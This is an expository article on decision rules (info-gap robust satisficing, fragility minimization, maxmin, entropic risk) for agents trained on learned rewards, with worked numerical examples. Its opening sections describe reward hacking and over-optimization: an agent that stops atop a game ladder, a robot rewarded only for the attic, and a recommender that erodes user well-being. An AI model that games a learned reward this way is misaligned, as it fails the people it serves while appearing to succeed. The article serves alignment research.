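# Robust satisficing versus pessimistic maximizing for agents with uncertain objectives

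## Why not simply maximize a learned reward?

Robust satisficing and pessimistic maximizing are two ways to choose among options whose value the chooser can only estimate. A robust satisficer fixes a result that would be good enough and picks the option that still reaches it when the estimates are badly wrong. A pessimistic maximizer judges each option by how badly it might turn out and picks the best by that measure. Engineers and conservation planners have used both kinds of rule. AI researchers now face the same choice, because they train many systems on an estimate of what people want.

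In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is the agent's way of acting; for a chatbot, it is the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The true reward is the quantity the designers want the policy to achieve. In chess, they can write it down. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for a helpful answer, so designers fit a learned reward to data on human preferences and train the policy on that reward.

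### Learning a reward from comparisons

The data are usually comparisons. A person sees two responses, or two short clips of an agent playing a game, and picks the better one. To turn picks into numbers, designers assume that a larger difference in reward makes the pick more predictable. The standard assumption is the logit model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

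If two responses have equal rewards, people have a 50% chance of picking either one. A reward lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only differences in reward, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. A neural network computes r, and training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

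Some errors in a learned reward come from scarce or noisy data and shrink as designers collect more comparisons. Others come from the logit model. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent, trained on people's choices between clips, climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People tend to prefer clips that show progress, and the fitted reward rewarded progress for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove a version of this result in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If people compare single steps and judge each step partly by what it will lead to, the fitted reward converges on the long-run value of a position instead of its immediate reward, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

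### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if none of this happens and the learned reward is right on average for every option, the option with the highest score will tend to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero and an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten such options it averages 1.54, all of which is overestimate because the true values are still zero.

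Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short general proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. It compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The overestimate on the chosen option is its estimate minus its true value. This is at least its estimate minus the best option's true value, since no option is worth more than the best one. That difference is at least the best option's own estimate minus its true value, since no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The error in the best option's estimate averages zero, so the overestimate on the chosen option averages zero or more.

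The curse weakens when one option is far better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes the choice. It also weakens when the estimates share their errors, since an error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The first condition offers little protection in a search over thousands of candidate responses, many of which are about equally good.

Overestimating an option's reward does not necessarily make it a bad choice, however. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises with the learned reward, at a rate equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true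 reward on average. Harder selection therefore gains less true reward than the learned reward indicates, but it never lowers the expected true reward. For that to fall, the errors must have a different structure. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the learned reward may keep favouring length far beyond the point where it helps.

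### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the general observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and its key ideas to earlier work by Donald Campbell and by Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. In AI, the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the learned reward but does badly on the true one.

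*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this strict definition, two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value these at 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every randomized one, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense. The result shows that some change of policy would raise the learned reward while lowering the true one, but not whether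 training would find it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to practice. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the stand-in reward to correlate with the true reward across the situations that policy encounters. Hacking has occurred if the policy that maximizes the stand-in earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the stand-in is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but the correlation breaks down once a policy optimizes for speed.

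A learned reward can diverge from true value by leaving out things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first. Then the optimizer diverts more and more of the limited attention and screen space from the unrewarded attributes, and total value falls below where it began. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes true value below any given level. These conditions include the substantial assumption that the neglected attributes can fall very far.

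### Optimization pressure and how to measure it

All of these results depend on how hard the optimizer pushes. Optimization pressure means how hard a process searches and selects for a high learned reward. Training normally starts from a reference policy, typically a language model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations, and researchers often measure the pressure by how far the new policy has moved from it. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

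KL = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the new policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's, and the sum runs over all responses. Suppose the reference policy answers a question politely half the time and bluntly half the time, and training raises the polite share to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the new policy always answered politely, the divergence would be 0.693 nats. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries has a divergence of 6.9 nats.

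There are two common ways of applying pressure. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which costs ln n − (n − 1)/n nats: 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Its standard objective, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write out, is the expected learned reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, so that the policy pays for straying. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

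KL divergence is a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimized, because a policy can diverge a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods.

### The over-optimization curves

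Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments gave the standard picture of what happens as optimization pressure rises. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They treated its scores as the true reward and used its preferences to label 100,000 comparisons. They then fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these comparisons, optimized GPT-3-era language models against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

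The gold score rose and then fell, while the learned score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Doubling the distance from its value at the peak, which quadruples the KL divergence, therefore removes the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did hardly better than chance. A larger policy started higher but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In their setting, a KL penalty worked like stopping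 early, in that it determined where on the curve training ended but did not raise the curve.

These numbers come from models that are long out of date, and the experiment used a gold model in place of a person. It therefore leaves out the errors people make in judging their own interests, and probably understates the problem. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and adds that a reward model that reasons better as a judge is not necessarily more robust to optimization.

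The 2022 study left unclear how much optimization pressure a given amount of data can support. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses this with a model in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further pressure brings no gain and risks over-optimization. More data helps only slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by about 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the peak rewards closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well there, at 0.990, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact curve.

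*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect reward over outcomes does catastrophically badly, while random behaviour is safe. Designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to avoid this through a better reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields something valuable. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximizes its reward without reservation. A different decision rule could change the second assumption.

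### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the scores by using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, then choosing the option with the highest corrected value. This removes the optimizer's curse if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim questions where those probabilities come from.

The answer depends on the distinction between risk and Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, the chooser doesn't know what will happen but knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Under Knightian uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown too. A learned reward involves both. For responses like those in the training data, designers can hold back some comparisons, count how often the learned reward gets them wrong, and treat the error as a risk. But optimization makes errors more harmful while moving the policy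 towards responses unlike any that people have compared, where the measured error rate is little guide to how large the errors are.

### Three rules and three policies

One alternative to maximizing is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), according to *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"* (Brown, 2004). In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon attacked the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the options and can calculate which is best. Real people cannot examine everything, so they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and stop at the first that meets it. Simon's argument was about the effort that search and computation take. Ben-Haim kept the idea of a good-enough result but justified it differently, arguing that an agent that asks for less can tolerate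 larger errors in its estimates.

The three rules, then, are these:

- Robust satisficing picks the option that still reaches an acceptable reward under the largest error.
- Maxmin picks the option whose worst reward, over a stated set of possibilities, is highest.
- Entropic risk picks the option with the highest expected reward after a deduction for uncertainty that counts bad outcomes more heavily than good ones.

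To compare the approaches, suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. Each has a best available guess at its true reward, called the nominal estimate, and an error scale, which is large where data are scarce. At a horizon of uncertainty α, a policy's true reward may differ from its nominal estimate by up to α times its error scale.

| Policy | Estimated reward | Error scale | Worst true reward at error size α |
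|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 − α |
| B | 7 | 3 | 7 − 3α |
| C | 12 | 8 | 12 − 8α |

Policy A might stay close to the reference policy, while C exploits a region where the learned reward is very high and comparisons are few. The true reward of C could be as low as 8 at α = 0.5, and as low as −4 at α = 2. A plain maximizer chooses C because its learned reward of 12 is the highest in the table, and it would still choose C if the error scale were 80.

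## How does a robust satisficer choose?

A robust satisficer weighs both the estimates and the error scales of policies A, B and C. The best-known method for doing this is Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, named for the gap between what a decision-maker knows and what they would need to know to make an ideal choice.

Ben-Haim is a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, and the theory grew out of engineering problems. According to Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?*, it began with the assay of material, moved on to mechanical systems and then mechanical reliability, and became a general theory of decisions in its fourth stage. In a typical reliability problem, a beam has a crack that nobody has been able to measure. An engineer can calculate how the beam would vibrate with any particular crack, but has no basis for saying how probable each crack is. The engineer therefore works out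 how far the crack could differ from the best guess before the vibration became unacceptable. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* recounts that Ben-Haim's books of 2001 and 2006 extended this approach to decisions of every kind. The decision maker works out how wrong the data and models can be while the chosen action still gives an adequate result.

### The parts of an info-gap analysis

An info-gap analysis needs a model of the result, a requirement, and a family of nested sets that describes the possible errors.

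The model, R(q, u), gives the reward from choosing option q when an uncertain quantity has the value u. For the beam, q is the design and u is the crack. For policies A, B and C, q is the policy and u is its true reward, which may differ from the estimate. The requirement, r, is the lowest acceptable reward. For results that should be kept low, such as vibration or cost, r is the highest acceptable value instead.

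Each of the nested sets contains every value of the uncertain quantity within a certain distance of the nominal estimate, and the horizon of uncertainty α sets that distance. Policy B has an estimate of 7 and an error scale of 3. At α = 0 its set contains only 7, at α = 1 it runs from 4 to 10, and at α = 2 from 1 to 13. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, gives four axioms for such sets:

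- Nesting: a set with a larger α contains every set with a smaller one.
- Contraction: at α = 0 only the estimate remains.
- Translation: a new estimate moves the sets without changing their shape.
- Linear expansion: doubling α doubles every distance from the estimate.

A year later, *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) kept nesting as the one basic axiom and described the others as common but optional.

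The uncertainty has two levels, because both α and the true value's position within a given set are unknown. The sets carry no probabilities, so the analysis does not treat a true reward of 7 as more likely than one of 4. Designers also do not have to specify how large the errors could be, as they must for a maxmin agent.

### The robustness function

To find how robust an option is, start at α = 0 and let the set grow. At each size, find the lowest reward that any value in the set would produce. The robustness, α̂, is the largest α at which this lowest reward still meets the threshold:

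α̂(q, r) = max { α : R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in the set of size α }

If an option's estimate already misses the threshold, no α qualifies, and Ben-Haim sets the option's robustness to zero. The robust satisficer calculates α̂ for every option and picks the option with the highest α̂. Unlike Simon's satisficer, it examines every option and is still an optimizer, because it maximizes robustness.

When the errors spread evenly around the estimate, the function reduces to

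robustness = (nominal estimate − threshold) / error scale

With a threshold of 3, policy B has 4 points to spare and an error scale of 3, so its robustness is 1.33. Its true reward is sure to reach 3 as long as the errors stay within 1.33 times their scale. The same calculation for all three policies gives:

| Threshold | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
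| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.25 | A |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | B |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B or C |
| 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | C |

These numbers are multiples of the error scale, not probabilities, so the more robust policy is not necessarily more likely to succeed.

The choice depends on the relative sizes of the error scales, not on their overall size. If all three scales doubled, every robustness would halve and the ranking would stay the same. But if the designers gave C a scale of 6 instead of 8, its robustness at threshold 3 would rise to 1.5 and C would replace B as the choice. With info-gap, the designers don't have to guess the largest error, but they still have to judge how much less they know about C than about B. This is hard to judge for a learned reward, because C has the fewest comparisons behind it.

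Ben-Haim's 2001 paper applies the formula to an investor who divides a fixed budget among several assets. The robustness of a portfolio is its estimated value minus the required value, divided by a measure of its uncertainty. If all the assets have the same estimated value, every portfolio has the same numerator, so the most robust portfolio is the least uncertain one. For example, if one of two assets can stray twice as far from its estimate as the other, and they cannot both stray to their limits at once, the most robust portfolio has 80% of the money in the steadier asset and 20% in the other. The required value doesn't affect this split, because it affects the choice only when the options differ in both estimated value and uncertainty.

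### What happens as the threshold rises

Each column of the table falls from top to bottom. Ben-Haim proved in 2000 that, in general, raising the threshold strictly lowers an option's robustness, provided the reward varies continuously. If the worst reward in a set meets the higher threshold, it exceeds the lower one, so the set can grow a little more before its worst reward falls below the lower threshold. The robustness of the best available option falls in the same way. Ben-Haim suggests the name "gambler's theorem" because the decision-maker has to choose how much safety to give up for how much reward, even though the calculation uses no probabilities.

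The paper illustrates the trade-off with a manufacturer who sells goods at a fixed price but is unsure what they will cost to make. The possible error in total cost grows in proportion to output. In this model the estimated profit keeps rising with output, so a plain maximizer would expand without limit. A robust satisficer chooses a finite output. With the exponent Ben-Haim uses for the graph, the most robust output is proportional to the square of the required profit, so doubling the required profit quadruples output.

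As the required profit rises, robustness falls steeply at first and then levels off. Ben-Haim remarks that a manufacturer willing to accept robustness that low "might as well 'go to the limit'" and demand a very large profit. The levelling-off comes from the cost function in this example and need not appear elsewhere, but a robust satisficer can make extreme choices without it. Among policies A, B and C, the satisficer chooses A for any threshold below 2.5, B between 2.5 and 4, and C between 4 and 12. At 12, C has zero robustness and the satisficer has become a plain maximizer.

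A demanding satisficer therefore picks the extreme policy. C is the most robust way to obtain a reward of 6, but it guarantees that reward only for errors up to 0.75. If the errors reach 2, C's true reward could be as low as −4, while A's would be at least 2. "Robust" here describes how much error a policy can tolerate while still meeting the threshold, and the rule doesn't limit how far the reward can fall below the threshold when the errors are larger.

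Ben-Haim expects the decision-maker to settle on a threshold only after seeing how robustness changes with it. They may then require less if a small concession adds a lot of robustness, or more if the increase reduces robustness only slightly. For an agent that receives its threshold as a fixed number, the designers would have to make this adjustment beforehand or build the ability to make it into the agent.

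### When robustness curves cross

Each policy's robustness, plotted against the threshold, is a line that slopes down and reaches zero at the policy's estimate. A's line starts highest but reaches zero at 4, while C's starts lowest and reaches zero at 12. A and B cross at a threshold of 2.5, where both have a robustness of 1.5, and B and C cross at 4, where both have a robustness of 1.0. The satisficer and the maximizer can disagree only when the lines cross. If one policy had both the highest estimate and the smallest error scale, its line would lie above the others throughout, and the two would always agree.

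Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, uses crossing curves to explain a puzzle about human choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Offered $1,000 for drawing a black ball, most people choose the first urn, which suggests they think the second has fewer than 51 black balls and so more than 49 white ones. Offered $1,000 for a white ball, they should then switch to the second urn, but most choose the first again.

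Suppose people guess that half the balls in the unknown urn are white, and that this guess may be wrong by twice as large a fraction as their estimate of the odds for the known urn. The unknown urn then has the higher estimated chance of a white ball, 50% against 49%, but its worst-case chance falls faster as the possible error grows. The two worst-case chances are equal, at about 48%, when the error for the known urn is only about 2%. Anyone who would settle for a lower chance of winning than that gets more robustness from the known urn, which is also clearly more robust when the prize is for black. This fits what people do, but it is weaker evidence that they are robust satisficers, because the analysis assumes the greater distrust of the unknown urn, and that assumption accounts for most of the result.

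The curves can also cross when one option involves a fixed loss. The lecture notes consider an animal that can keep feeding where it is or travel to a richer patch. Suppose it expects to gain 10 units of energy by staying and 15 by moving, but would use 3 on the journey. Moving has the higher estimated net gain, 12 against 10. Suppose too that both gains may fall short of their estimates by the same fraction, while the energy used on the journey is certain. If the animal needs 5 units, it can tolerate a shortfall of 50% by staying but only 47% by moving. The curves cross at a need of 6 units, above which moving is more robust.

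The satisficer always chooses the same option as the maximizer when it requires the chosen option to beat the other by at least some margin. The lecture notes describe an agent that is unsure how much it values certain prizes and must choose between two lotteries over them. Any error in those values affects both choices through the same number, the difference in value between the lotteries. Both choices therefore have the same error scale, and the one with the higher estimate is more robust at any margin. This matters for learned rewards, because a reward fitted to comparisons determines only differences. A useful threshold has to refer to something outside the pair, such as the reference policy's average score, so that options far from that policy can have larger error scales than options near it.

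### Opportuneness

Errors can also make an outcome better than estimated. Info-gap theory measures this with a second function, opportuneness, which is the smallest α at which an option could reach a hoped-for windfall. Smaller values are better because a smaller surprise would be enough. For the three policies, opportuneness equals the windfall minus the estimate, divided by the error scale. A windfall of 15 would require an α of 11 for A, 2.67 for B and 0.38 for C.

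C's wide errors make it fragile but also opportune. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 therefore has to choose between robustness and opportuneness, while with a threshold of 6, C is best on both. Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to consider robustness first and use opportuneness to choose between options that are otherwise close. This tie-breaker would be dangerous for an agent with a learned reward. At a threshold of 4, B and C are equally robust, so the agent would choose C, the policy whose high score the designers have least reason to trust.

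### Minimizing fragility

Info-gap robustness measures how large the errors must be before an option can fail. It takes no account of how badly the option fails after that. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, put forward a newer rule that does. Their decision-maker also begins with a threshold, written τ, but then picks the option with the lowest fragility. Fragility is the smallest k, zero or greater, for which

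reward ≥ τ − k × (size of the error), for every possible error

An option with a fragility of 2 may fall short of the threshold by at most 2 points for each unit of error.

Long and colleagues wrote their main version for managers with limited data, such as a planner with 52 weekly demand records. In this version, the target applies to the average result, and the "error" is the distance between the distribution of past records and the true distribution. They mostly measure this distance by how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The formula above is the special case with a single estimate and no probabilities.

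Suppose the errors for policies A, B and C have no upper limit. C's worst reward at error α is 12 − 8α, and with a threshold of 3 it must never drop below 3 − kα. C starts 9 points above the threshold, but if k were less than 8, a large enough error would still push its worst reward below 3 − kα. The smallest k that works is therefore 8, which is C's fragility. By the same argument, the fragility of each policy equals its error scale, which is 1 for A, 3 for B and 8 for C. At threshold 3, this rule selects A, while info-gap selects B.

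If a policy's estimate is below the threshold, its fragility is infinite, because it falls short even with zero error. When errors are unlimited, the rule therefore chooses the policy with the smallest error scale among those whose estimates reach the threshold. It chooses A for thresholds up to 4, B for those above 4 and up to 7, and C above 7. At threshold 6 it chooses B, whereas info-gap already chooses C.

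An agent that minimizes fragility is thus slower to choose the extreme policy, but it protects the threshold less well. With a threshold of 3 and an error of 1.2, B's worst reward is 3.4, while A's is 2.8, which falls below the threshold. At an error of 3, A has the better worst reward, 1 compared with −2 for B.

Nobody has to specify a set of likely errors, but the choice can still depend on which errors are possible. If no error could exceed 1.2, for example, B would never fall below 3, so its fragility would be zero and both rules would select it. At threshold 3, the fragility rule prefers B when the largest possible error is between about 1.1 and 1.5, and A when it is larger. If it is below about 1.1, C never falls below 3 either and ties with B.

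Long and colleagues show that fragility has five properties, and *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) proves the same five for errors around a single forecast. Fragility is zero if the option always meets the threshold and infinite if it misses the threshold at the estimate. Larger shortfalls never lower fragility, doubling all the shortfalls doubles it, and the fragility of two shortfalls added together is at most the sum of their separate fragilities. Doubling every shortfall does not change info-gap robustness, however, because the option still begins to fail at the same error.

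Zhao and colleagues also show how to measure errors in forecasts from a black box such as a neural network. They compare the forecasts with real outcomes that the network did not see in training and score each forecast by its error. With 99 such scores, a new case's score will be no higher than the 95th smallest with at least 95% probability. Multiplying that 95th score by the fragility bounds the shortfall with the same confidence. This assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and optimizing a learned reward makes that less likely.

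### Where the threshold comes from

Both rules make the threshold the designer's main input. In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) argue that people can often name a threshold more easily than a range of errors. Their example is insulin dosing. Patients often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal, and a plausible range for these mistakes is hard to work out. But doctors have a standard range of safe blood sugar levels after a meal, which can serve as the threshold.

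A learned reward has no such natural scale. Long and colleagues suggest setting the target as a proportion of the best estimated result. They accept a loss relative to that result because the optimizer's curse makes the result unlikely to be achieved. This works less well if the highest estimate is itself the error. In the example, the best estimate is C's 12, so a 90% target would be 10.8. Only C's estimate reaches that, so both rules would choose C. If C's learned reward rose to 100 because the policy had found a flaw in it, the target would rise to 90, whereas a threshold drawn from the reference policy's results would not rise with it.

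### RS-1, RS-2 and RS-G

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, connect the two forms of robust satisficing. They consider an agent that picks an action x, after which an adversary shifts the action by some amount δ, as when a machine doesn't carry out a setting exactly. The agent knows its threshold but not how far the adversary can go. With f for the reward and d for the size of the shift, they define three rules:

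- RS-1 picks the action with the smallest k such that f(x + δ) ≥ τ − k·d for every shift. This is Long and colleagues' fragility.
- RS-2 picks the action with the largest radius ε such that f(x + δ) ≥ τ for every shift no larger than ε. This has the same form as info-gap robustness.
- RS-G picks the action with the smallest k such that f(x + δ) ≥ τ − (k·d)^p for every shift, where p is a number the designer chooses, at least 1.

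Saday and colleagues picture each guarantee as a cone hanging from the threshold, with its point at the chosen action. A smaller k makes the cone wider, so the guaranteed reward falls more slowly as the shift grows. At p = 1 the sides are straight, and RS-G is the same as RS-1. A larger p makes the cone flatter near its point and steeper further out, so the guarantee stays close to the threshold for small shifts and drops quickly for large ones.

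As p grows without limit, RS-G becomes RS-2. If k·d is below 1, (k·d)^p approaches zero and the guaranteed reward approaches τ, but if k·d is above 1, (k·d)^p grows without limit and the guarantee becomes worthless. The threshold therefore holds within a radius of 1/k, which is largest when k is smallest.

The same formulas apply to errors in an estimated reward. With a threshold of 3 and no limit on the errors, the values of k for the three policies are:

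| Power p | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (RS-1) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 | A |
| 5 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.836 | B |
| Infinite (RS-2) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 | B |

Values can be compared only within a row, because k has different units for each p. The choice switches from A to B at a power of about 4.8. The bottom row lists the reciprocals of the info-gap robustness values in the earlier table, so B's 1.33 becomes 0.75.

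Saday and colleagues recommend a larger p when large disturbances are unlikely. Strong optimization of a learned reward makes large errors more likely, so by their reasoning a smaller p is better in that case. With a small p and a threshold of 3, a robust satisficer chooses policy A. They leave the problem of having an agent learn p to future work.

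## How do maxmin and entropic-risk agents choose?

Neither pessimistic rule needs a threshold. For maxmin, the designers instead specify the uncertainty set, which is the set of possibilities the agent considers. For entropic risk, the agent takes into account every result it considers possible, and the designers choose how much extra weight it gives the bad ones.

### Wald's rule

Maxmin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. An early example in Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*, is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. For any given share, the inspector can calculate a sampling plan's average loss, counting both wrong decisions and the cost of testing. One plan may do best when 2% of the batch is defective and another when 10% is. If the inspector knew how probable each share was,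 they could pick the plan with the lowest loss overall. Wald thought these probabilities were usually unknown and might not even exist. In that case, he considered it reasonable to pick the plan whose largest average loss is smallest. A loss is a negative reward, so Wald's "minimax" rule for losses is the same as "maxmin" for rewards.

Wald compared the problem to a game in which Nature picks the share of defective goods and the inspector picks the plan. He admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the inspector's loss, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. The comparison is less far-fetched for a learned reward, because the option with the highest estimated reward tends to be overestimated (the optimizer's curse), even without an adversary.

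For policies A, B and C, let the uncertainty set contain every error up to a fixed horizon α. The worst true rewards are then:

| Largest error considered (α) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | C |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | B |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 | A |

The agent chooses C when α is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 1.5, and A when it is above 1.5. Designers therefore get the extreme policy if they consider errors up to 0.9, but not if they consider errors up to 1.1. They have to choose α, whereas a satisficer's designers choose a threshold, and critics of info-gap argue that the two choices are equivalent.

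At α = 1.2, the maxmin agent acts exactly like a plain maximizer whose estimates are 2.8, 3.4 and 2.4. Wald proved more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, the minimax choice is also the best choice for someone whose belief about the unknown quantity is what he called the least favourable distribution. A maxmin agent can therefore search just as hard as a plain maximizer, but for a different reward.

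### Maxmin expected utility

Wald's rule uses no probabilities for the unknown quantity. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) extends it to people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on a single set of them. Its example is Ellsberg's puzzle with a $100 prize and a known urn of 50 black and 50 red balls. People again tend to prefer the known urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn would justify this.

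A set of probabilities can explain a preference for the known urn. Suppose someone thinks that the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. A bet on either color from that urn is then worth at least $40 on average, while a bet on either color from the known urn is worth $50. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected value will therefore choose the known urn, whichever color they bet on.

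Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which patterns of choice fit this rule. Two of their axioms set it apart from ordinary expected utility:

- Certainty independence: if someone prefers one option to another, they still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same option whose prospects don't depend on the unknown.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

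The unknown urn shows why a lottery can help. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a person a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. This raises the worst expected value from $40 to $50. Under ordinary expected utility theory, the coin toss would be worth the same as either bet, because the theory requires independence for mixtures with any option, so hedging adds no value.

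Their theorem adds three standard requirements: a consistent ranking of all options, continuity, and a preference for options that are at least as good in every state. Anyone who meets all five conditions chooses as if they had a utility function and a set of probability distributions, and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their choices determine the set uniquely. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. The theorem describes how a consistent pessimist chooses, but designers can't use it to decide what the set should contain.

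### The shape of the uncertainty set

The usual set in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a ball around the estimated reward. The designers choose the ball's radius and how to measure distance. The distance measure matters as soon as an agent can mix its options.

At α = 1, policies B and C both have a worst reward of 4. An agent that follows each half the time has an estimated reward of 9.5. If B and C can both have their largest error at once, the worst reward of this mixture is also 4. Suppose instead that the errors share a limit, so that when each is divided by its own error scale, their squares sum to at most 1. The largest error on C then leaves B at its estimate. The worst reward of the mixture rises to 9.5 − √(1.5² + 4²) = 5.2, so the agent prefers the mixture to either policy.

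*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for an agent that acts over many steps. The paper lets the distribution of rewards differ from the one fitted to data by an average distance of up to θ. A policy's worst expected reward is then its estimated reward minus θ times the length of a vector that records how often the policy takes each action in each state. With ordinary Euclidean distance and a single step, this length is 1 for a policy that always takes one action and 0.5 for a policy that divides its choices equally among four, so the second policy's penalty is half as large. The penalty discourages concentrating on one action whether or not that action is the uncertain one, unless the designers also build the size of the likely error in each action's reward into the distance.

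With other sets, maxmin becomes a familiar method. Liu and colleagues recover ordinary reward maximization when the set contains only the estimate. They also show that, under a mild condition, an agent that must keep several costs below fixed limits can be a maxmin agent. The adversary chooses how much weight to put on each cost's excess over its limit, and a large enough weight makes it not worthwhile for the agent to exceed any limit.

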